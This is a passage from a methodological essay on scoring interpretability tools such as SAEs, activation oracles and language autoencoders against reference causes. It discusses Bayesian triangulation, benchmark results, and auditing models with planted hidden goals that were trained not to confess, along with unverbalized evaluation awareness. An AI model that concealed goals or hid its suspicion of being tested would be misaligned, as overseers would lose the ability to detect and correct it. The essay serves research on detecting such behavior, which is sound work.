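The behavior may also have several causes. Suppose the assistant gives undeserved praise to 70% of weak essays. Deleting the mention of effort reduces this to 45%, and deleting the mention of being in first year reduces it to 50%. By CHIVE's thresholds, neither drop is large enough to count as an effect, but an SAE might have an active feature for each mention. If the investigator records only "yes" or "no", the results from the SAE and the edits will conflict for both causes, although each cause accounts for part of the praise. She should report the size of each effect and test both deletions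 together.

Finally, the methods may address different senses of "cause". For example, a prompt edit may point to the words "first-year" while steering points to a flattery state. The formula doesn't apply here because the results concern different claims. The investigator should report the two claims separately, because averaging them into one "moderately supported" cause would lose what each experiment found.

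### Why the correlation is hard to know

The investigator can't estimate $q$ just from how often two methods agree. In the running example with $q = 0.5$, the methods agree on 84% of claims, but two independent methods that are each right 91% of the time also agree on 84%. If both methods support her claim, the probability that it is true is 0.72 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know which of the methods' answers were right.

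That requires behaviors whose causes she already knows. Kim and colleagues could measure shared errors among language models because multiple-choice questions have answer keys, but natural behaviors don't. She also needs a fair number of cases. With 50 false causes, each method would support about ten. The two methods would agree in supporting about two of the 50 if $q$ were 0 and about six if it were 0.5, and chance could easily move either count by one or two. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of her estimate is about 0.14, so a 95% interval extends roughly 0.28 on either side. She could propose ten false causes for each of five behaviors, but errors on the same behavior tend to be correlated, so the 50 cases would give her less information than 50 independent ones.

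Planted behaviors have known causes, but the estimate from them may not carry over to natural behaviors. Training on many consistent examples may leave a strong, clean trace that any method can find. A natural behavior may have a faint trace or several overlapping ones, and two methods may then rely on the same misleading signal. The correlation on natural behaviors could be higher or lower than on planted ones. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, call a result internally valid if it holds for the population that produced the data, and externally valid if it holds for a different one. Testing more planted behaviors would improve only internal validity.

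### Reporting a range

The investigator can't measure $q$ well, but she can show how her conclusion changes with it. The table does this for two methods that both support the claim. It uses three starting probabilities because colleagues may disagree about those too.

| Correlation $q$ | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
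| 0.25 | 8.5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The starting probability matters at least as much as the correlation here. Someone who began with a probability of 0.1 would still doubt the claim at a correlation of 0.25, while someone who began at 0.5 would find it likely even if the second method added no evidence.

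Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe similar exercises in causal research, where a sensitivity analysis tests how well a finding would survive an unmeasured confounder. They warn that worst-case versions can make results look less stable than they are. The worst case here is $q = 1$, where two methods always count as one. If the investigator reported the full range every time, she would give a second SAE and a prompt edit the same credit. She can narrow the range using her list of what each method depends on. For a second SAE trained on the same text and labeled by the same model, she might use 0.5 to 1, and for a prompt edit judged by teachers, 0 to 0.4. These ranges are judgments, so she should publish her reasons for them.

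She can also work backward from the decision she has to make. Suppose the university will change the assistant's instructions only if the claim is at least 75% likely. Starting from 0.3, that takes a likelihood ratio of at least 7, which two supporting methods reach only if $q$ is at most 0.375. Readers can judge whether the correlation is above 0.375 more easily than they can estimate its exact value. She should also show the result for other values of $s$ and $f$, because the 80% and 20% are no better known than $q$.

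### The debate over varied evidence

In the formula, a lower correlation always makes agreement more convincing. Philosophers call the general principle the variety-of-evidence thesis. It says that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Several philosophers have found conditions under which the thesis fails.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* and again in a 2003 book, compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer that gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whatever the truth. In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. The instruments test for something that is present 90% of the time if the hypothesis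 is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomizer gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, while two from separate instruments raise it to only 0.77.

The single instrument does better because its reports also provide evidence about its reliability. A randomizer that rarely gives a positive report is unlikely to give two in a row. After two positive reports, the chance that the single instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 76%. With separate instruments, the chance rises to only 46% for each. If $a$ is the probability that a randomizer gives a positive report and $r$ is the chance that an instrument is reliable, two instruments are better only when $(1-a)(1-r) < 1/2$. They are always better if a randomizer gives a positive report at least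 half the time.

The result depends on unreliable instruments giving random answers. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave this way. A researcher who computes the same correlation twice from the same data gets the same number both times, even if the number is a bad guide to the cause. An SAE likewise gives identical readings when run twice on the same transcripts. A language model that guesses may give different answers when asked again, so asking several times can expose guessing, but it won't expose a misconception that the model repeats every time.

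Claveau therefore modeled an unreliable source as one with a fixed bias, which always reports yes or always reports no. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources are always better than two that share their reliability completely. But the thesis failed again when he allowed partial independence, because a small increase in independence sometimes weakened the confirmation. This happened only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and he suggested the thesis might apply only to sources that are reasonably trustworthy.

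*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later paper by Claveau and Grenier, closed off that escape. It kept the fixed biases but let the sources test different consequences of the hypothesis. In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable and an 8% chance of being biased toward yes. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and each of two consequences holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. One positive report raises the probability to 0.79. A positive report on the other consequence then lowers it to 0.67, whereas repeating the original test would have left it at 0.79. The probability falls because a true hypothesis produces both consequences only about 11% of the time, while a source biased toward yes always reports both. After the two reports, the chance of such a bias has risen from 8% to 67%.

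An investigator could meet the same problem if she used one language model to look for several uncommon signs of flattery in the assistant's replies. If the model reports every sign she asks about, she should suspect that it answers yes regardless of what the replies contain. She could quickly find out by asking about a few signs she knows are absent.

Claveau and Grenier found that a slight increase in the variety of consequences did not strengthen confirmation in about 28% of the combinations of values they examined. They caution that such shares are not probabilities, because some combinations are more realistic than others. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". That seems fair, and a rule that is usually right is still useful to an investigator who can seldom measure how her methods fail.

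In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes stress that how much consistent results support a hypothesis depends on how one models unreliability. In their model, set out in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), reliable instruments make random errors, and biased ones lean toward an answer without always giving it. This probably describes a probe or an auto-label better than either extreme does.

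The formula with $q$ can't produce any of these reversals because it fixes the rates of 80% and 20% in advance, so agreement can't change the investigator's opinion of the methods. Fixed rates are reasonable for a method with a track record on similar models. But a new tool may not work on this model at all, so agreement is also evidence about the tool. In that case the investigator needs a model like Claveau and Grenier's, or a test on cases with known answers before she relies on the tool.

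Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend triangulation without using starting probabilities or likelihood ratios. Their example is the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who in the 1890s estimated the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia by four methods, including what families said they earned and how their homes looked. He trusted none of them fully and looked for answers on which at least three agreed. Heesen and colleagues count each method's answer as a vote. A triangulator accepts the answer with the most votes and breaks ties at random, while a "purist" picks one method and accepts its answer.

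Suppose three independent methods each choose among four possible answers, picking the right one a third of the time and each wrong one two-ninths of the time. A researcher who takes the majority answer, choosing at random when all three methods disagree, is right in 29 of 81 cases, compared with 27 of 81 for one who relies on a single method. The majority answer is still better if one method is perfect and the other two guess at random. It is then right 9 times in 16, while a researcher who picks one method at random is right half the time. Someone who knows which method is perfect should use it alone. This argument for combining methods therefore applies to researchers who don't know which method to trust, and it assumes that the methods err independently.

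The advantage can disappear if the methods aren't independent. If the two guessing methods always gave the same guess, they would outvote the perfect method every time, and the triangulator would be right only a quarter of the time. Heesen and colleagues don't settle how much correlation would undo their results, but they advise counting methods that almost always agree as one. Here that would leave two votes, and the triangulator would be right 5 times in 8, the same as someone who picked one of the two at random. Counting a second SAE as a separate vote could do similar harm if both SAEs were trained on the same text and outvoted a sound prompt edit.

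The triangulator's advantage can also come from breaking ties at random. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin works through an example with one perfect method, two guessing methods and three possible answers. The triangulator is right in 17 of 27 cases and the purist in 15. Without the random choice, the triangulator is also right in 15, so the whole advantage comes from guessing in ties. Trpin recommends withholding judgment when no answer has the most votes. A triangulator who does this is wrong in 6 cases and gives no answer in another 6, while the purist is wrong in 12. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. For the essay assistant, naming the wrong cause could lead the university to rewrite instructions that had nothing to do with the praise and then stop looking for the cause.

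## Scoring the tool against a cause it did not name

Suppose teachers count far fewer compliments when the student's message no longer mentions effort, and rewording the message in other ways makes little difference. The investigator now has a reference cause that doesn't depend on the SAE, so she can check whether the SAE would have led her to it.

Testing the tool on one behavior shows only whether it was right that time. To estimate its accuracy, a researcher needs a set of behaviors whose causes she has established without using the tool. With 40 behaviors, the estimate for a tool that is right half the time would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

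### The protocol

The investigator first establishes the reference causes without the tool, by editing prompts or by changing the training data and retraining. If a colleague has already run the SAE on some of the behaviors, the investigator leaves those behaviors out or asks someone who hasn't seen the SAE's results to establish their causes.

She then freezes the reference by writing down each cause, the experiment behind it, and the rule for deciding whether an answer matches. The rule matters most for near misses. If the reference is "the student mentions effort" and the SAE's label is "encouraging a beginner", she might talk herself into a match after seeing the label. Listing the answers that count beforehand makes that harder.

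Whoever runs the tool shouldn't know the reference cause. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separates these roles by using two language models. One sees a tool's output and proposes what the model under study does. The other, a judge, is given the answer and grades the proposal. The investigator can also hide from the judge which proposals were made with access to the tool.

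The test should include plausible wrong causes, because a tool can do well on easy comparisons without distinguishing a true account from a false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates this with the kind of tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the Russian replies. A scoring model matched the tool's texts to the right activations among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, where chance is 2.5%. When the researchers made one claim in each text false, the matching still succeeded 94.9% of the time. The false claim added only 0.06 degrees to the error in rebuilding the activations from the text, compared with 23.86 degrees for a text about different activations. The texts were specific enough to identify their activations, but the scores barely changed when a claim was false.

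The investigator also needs a baseline, someone with the same transcripts, time and number of guesses but without the tool. Without this comparison, a tool may seem to uncover a hidden rule that anyone could have learned by questioning the model, a problem that *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls the "elicitation confounder". *Pando* also proves that an ideal predictor gains from a tool only if the tool's output contains information about the model's answer that the transcripts and the model's own explanations lack. Unlike an ideal predictor, a real one can do worse with extra information if it misreads it.

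The person using the tool must not run the experiment that produced the reference. If she can delete the sentence about effort from the prompt and sample new replies, she will find the cause regardless of what the SAE shows. Karvonen and colleagues also forbid steering and swapping activations in their test, since either could approximate the prompt edit. Under this rule, a reference from prompt edits can score only tools that read activations. To score steering, an investigator would need a different kind of reference, such as a record of what researchers trained into the model.

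### A test of three tools on natural behaviors

Karvonen and colleagues ran a test of this kind using the prompt edits from CHIVE, their pipeline for investigating unexpected behaviors. Each item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Claims were labeled true or false using the pipeline's thresholds of 50 and 15 points, respectively. The false claims were plausible because they came from ideas that the investigating agent had found promising enough to test.

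Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline version it had only the transcript. In the other versions it could also call one of these tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle, which answered a question about the activations in a stretch of the transcript that Opus chose.
- A natural language autoencoder, which described the activations at up to 32 positions per call.
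- An SAE, which listed the 15 most active features at up to 32 positions per call, with their auto-labels.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Models from two other companies repeated Opus's task.

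| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini scored much lower with the natural language autoencoder. The tools also didn't improve Opus's score on 1,497 claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B.

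Several attempts to get more from the tools produced no clear gain. For Opus and Gemma-3-27B, varying the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64 changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Giving Opus the natural language autoencoder's text for every position at once on short transcripts did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. The result was the same on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims.

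### What the tools' outputs contained

Opus did use the tools. With the natural language autoencoder, it reversed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these reversals were to "the edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly canceled.

In one earlier run, the natural language autoencoder misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated function, and changing that default eliminated the behavior. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's texts were full of references to famous streamers. After reading them, Opus lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

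In the other example, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The claim was that adding a requirement to "respond to user questions in natural language" would change the recommendation. Nothing in the tool's texts suggested that Gemma was distinguishing models that write text from models that don't. Opus concluded that the added requirement wouldn't help and correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25.

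The tool's texts usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior, but almost never included an explicit statement that one caused the other. A language model searched for such statements and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the texts for every position, not just the ones Opus had picked, raised the figure to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what Opus could already see. The researchers did not examine the SAE's or the activation oracle's outputs in this way.

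Karvonen and colleagues offer several explanations. Activations may not contain the causal relationship, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or the connections between its components. The relationship may be present in the activations but beyond what current tools extract, or the predictor may need more help using the tools. Their experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. Karvonen and colleagues also don't know the highest possible score, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

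Newer versions of the tools may do better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method to use several layers and positions and to make fewer false claims. The extended versions did better on tests such as recognizing that a hint had misled a model, although longer training sometimes lowered the scores. Those tests don't measure whether the extended versions would beat a reader of the transcript on CHIVE's claims.

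### Guessing the cause from a description

Supporters of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting causes that researchers can then test in other ways. The scores above measure how well a predictor judges a cause that someone else has proposed, so they might not reflect this benefit.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore checked whether the tool was needed to suggest causes. The two older Claude models had often guessed the cause of the Russian replies from a description, and they did the same for the three other case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published. In these, a model ignored a calculator's wrong output and reported the right answer, chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, and kept stating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted. Both Claude models had finished training before the case studies appeared.

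In all three cases, the tool's suggested cause was among each model's first three guesses in at least 8 of 10 attempts. The researchers expect that a leading model will rarely fail to produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, choosing between candidate causes is harder than generating them, and a tool that only adds candidates contributes little.

The experiment probably somewhat overstates how well the guessers do. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included revealing details. Four published cases are also a small and selective sample. Even if a list of 100 guesses contains the cause, testing each guess takes an experiment, so a tool that put the right one near the top would save a lot of work. The researchers accept that the tools may be useful for scanning many transcripts for oddities. Given the experiment's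 results, the protocol should let the investigator without the tool ask a language model for guesses.

### Why planted behaviors give a better impression

The tools in CHIVE's test had done well on planted behaviors, where the reference cause comes from the researchers' records. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) found a model's hidden goal, and that SAEs were among the techniques they used.

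Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model through ordinary chat, with or without an added tool, and made ten guesses at the planted behavior. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

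The effect of tools that read or alter activations depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior and how strongly they had trained the model against confessing it. With the milder training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents describing the behavior, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations of it. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points for both kinds of model.

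SAEs helped little on any kind of model. Their one striking success was on a model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, where an SAE raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But simply having the model complete many passages of text succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and that method also had the highest success rate across all 56 models, 58.0%. Comparing the SAE only with ordinary chat would have shown a large gain but missed that a simpler method worked better.

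Part of the tools' success on planted behaviors may come from traces that ordinary training doesn't leave. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Even on the first few words, the difference pointed to the subject of the extra training. An agent that could see this information identified the broad subject for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent without it identified the subject for 39%, even though it could make 50 exchanges.

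When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared. General chat training left little or no trace. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' explanation of their own result. A planted behavior often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the text, such as cats in a conversation about physics. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so it doesn't stand out.

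Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects an activation oracle's success when the behavior is equally strong. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions, and adjusted each method so that the quirk appeared about equally often. The oracle's success still varied widely within each group of models, and the method that made the quirk easiest to find often differed between groups. In a more realistic version, the researchers built the quirk into the model's original preference training, and the oracle was right only 10.8% of the time on average. When they trained new models on replies written by the quirky ones, its success fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. They left SAEs out of the main results because they found little valid signal in them.

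A poorly made model can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 19 of the models with planted quirks. The logit lens, which lists the words a model's intermediate activations point toward, did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of the models had become so damaged that they repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. The paper recommends measuring such damage before using a model to judge a tool.

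Even without these problems, SAEs don't reliably help on planted behaviors. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest. When the models gave honest reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, methods that use gradients to estimate each fact's influence raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while SAEs and the logit lens didn't reliably help. The analysis suggests that SAEs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, while gradients reflected which ones affected the decision.

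### Correcting for errors in the reference

The agreement formula from earlier can also correct a tool's score for errors in the reference. It gives the expected agreement $A$ from the tool's accuracy $t$, the reference's accuracy $r$ and the number of candidate causes $k$. Let

$$e = \frac{1-r}{k-1}$$

be the chance that the reference matches the tool when the tool is wrong. Solving the formula, which assumes independent errors, for the tool's accuracy gives

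$$t = \frac{A - e}{r - e}$$

Suppose the SAE's answer matches the reference in 60% of cases, the reference is right 90% of the time, and there are five candidates. Then $e = 0.025$ and $t = 0.575/0.875$, or about 0.66. With 100 cases, the 95% interval for $t$ is about 0.55 to 0.77.

The correction depends heavily on $r$. The table keeps agreement at 60% and the number of candidates at five.

| Reference's accuracy $r$ | Tool's estimated accuracy $t$ |
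|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 |

An evaluator could make the tool look better by assuming a poor reference, so she should choose $r$ before seeing the score and report results for several values of $r$. An estimate above 1 means that $r$ is too low or that the tool and the reference share errors.

She can learn something about $r$ by repeating the reference experiments. If two runs of a yes-or-no experiment are each right with probability $r$ and err independently, they agree with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$. CHIVE's replication rate of about 90% would correspond to $r$ of about 0.95. But some errors repeat across runs, so the true $r$ may be lower. For example, if deleting the sentence about effort also makes every message less personal, both runs will wrongly show effort to be the cause.

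Errors that the tool and the reference share make the corrected score too high. Suppose the reference is wrong in 10% of cases and the SAE makes the same mistake in all of them, perhaps because both confuse effort with a personal tone. If the SAE is right in 50% of cases overall, the two agree on those 50% and on the 10% where both are wrong, so agreement is again 60%. The formula gives 0.66, but the SAE's true accuracy is 0.50.

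The evaluator can avoid assuming independence by reporting a range. The tool can share the reference's wrong answer in at most $1-r$ of cases, and it can be right where the reference is wrong in at most $1-r$ of cases. Its accuracy must therefore be between $A-(1-r)$ and $A+(1-r)$, or 0.50 and 0.70 in this example, before allowing for sampling error. The more mistakes the tool shares with the reference, the closer its true accuracy is to the bottom of the range.

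She should apply the same correction to the investigator without the tool. The difference between the two scores then grows by a factor of $1/(r-e)$, or 1.14 here, so a measured gain of 4 points becomes about 4.6. Independent errors in the reference make a real gain look smaller but don't reverse it. They can't by themselves explain why the tools in CHIVE's test showed no gain, unless the true gain was very small.

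### Causes that prompt edits cannot reach

The main objection to this protocol is that a reference built from prompt edits contains only causes that prompt edits can find. An SAE might be poor at identifying which words in a prompt led a model to a wrong answer, but good at detecting when the model represents the prompt as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. The protocol would measure only the first ability, though the second may be the reason for using an SAE.

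Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is a proxy, since anyone who could run the prompt edit wouldn't need a tool to predict its result. They argue that developers most need these tools for questions that nothing else can check, so nobody can score the tools on those questions directly. The best substitute is to ask the same kind of question, why a model did something unusual, in cases where an experiment can supply the answer. A tool that fails in those cases deserves less trust where its answers can't be checked. They add that many of the prompt edits work by changing how the model interprets its input, as when "hooked" suggested addiction, so the test does involve internal states.

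How much a null result should lower trust in a tool depends on how closely its performance on CHIVE's claims is connected to its reliability about hidden suspicion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the tool is reliable about hidden suspicion, and expects a reliable tool to show a gain on CHIVE's claims 70% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. After a null result, her probability falls to $0.3/(0.3+0.8)$, or 27%. If someone else also starts at 50% but puts those chances at 40% and 30%, her probability falls only to 46%. Both are responding correctly to the same result, so they disagree about how the tool works, and more claims of the same kind won't resolve that.

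The null result also might not carry over because a reader of the transcript already scored 0.81 in CHIVE's test, which left less for a tool to add. A transcript may reveal nothing about an unspoken suspicion, and in that case even a mediocre tool could help. However, the tools also didn't help in a version of the test with Qwen3-8B's written reasoning turned on, even on 933 claims that the transcript reader was unsure about. But that reader still scored 0.78 on those claims, so the transcripts were quite informative.

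The misleading outputs are harder to excuse. When the natural language autoencoder made Opus think of famous streamers, Opus could have caught the mistake by rereading the prompt, and the researchers could confirm it by changing the default value. An investigator asking about a hidden suspicion can't use either check.

One way to extend the protocol is to plant a reference cause that prompt edits can't isolate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to study unspoken suspicion of being tested, which could supply such a cause. The researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and they present the options in both orders because the oracle may favor the one it read last. But if the model's training leaves a trace like those Minder and colleagues found, the oracle may detect the training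 rather than the suspicion.
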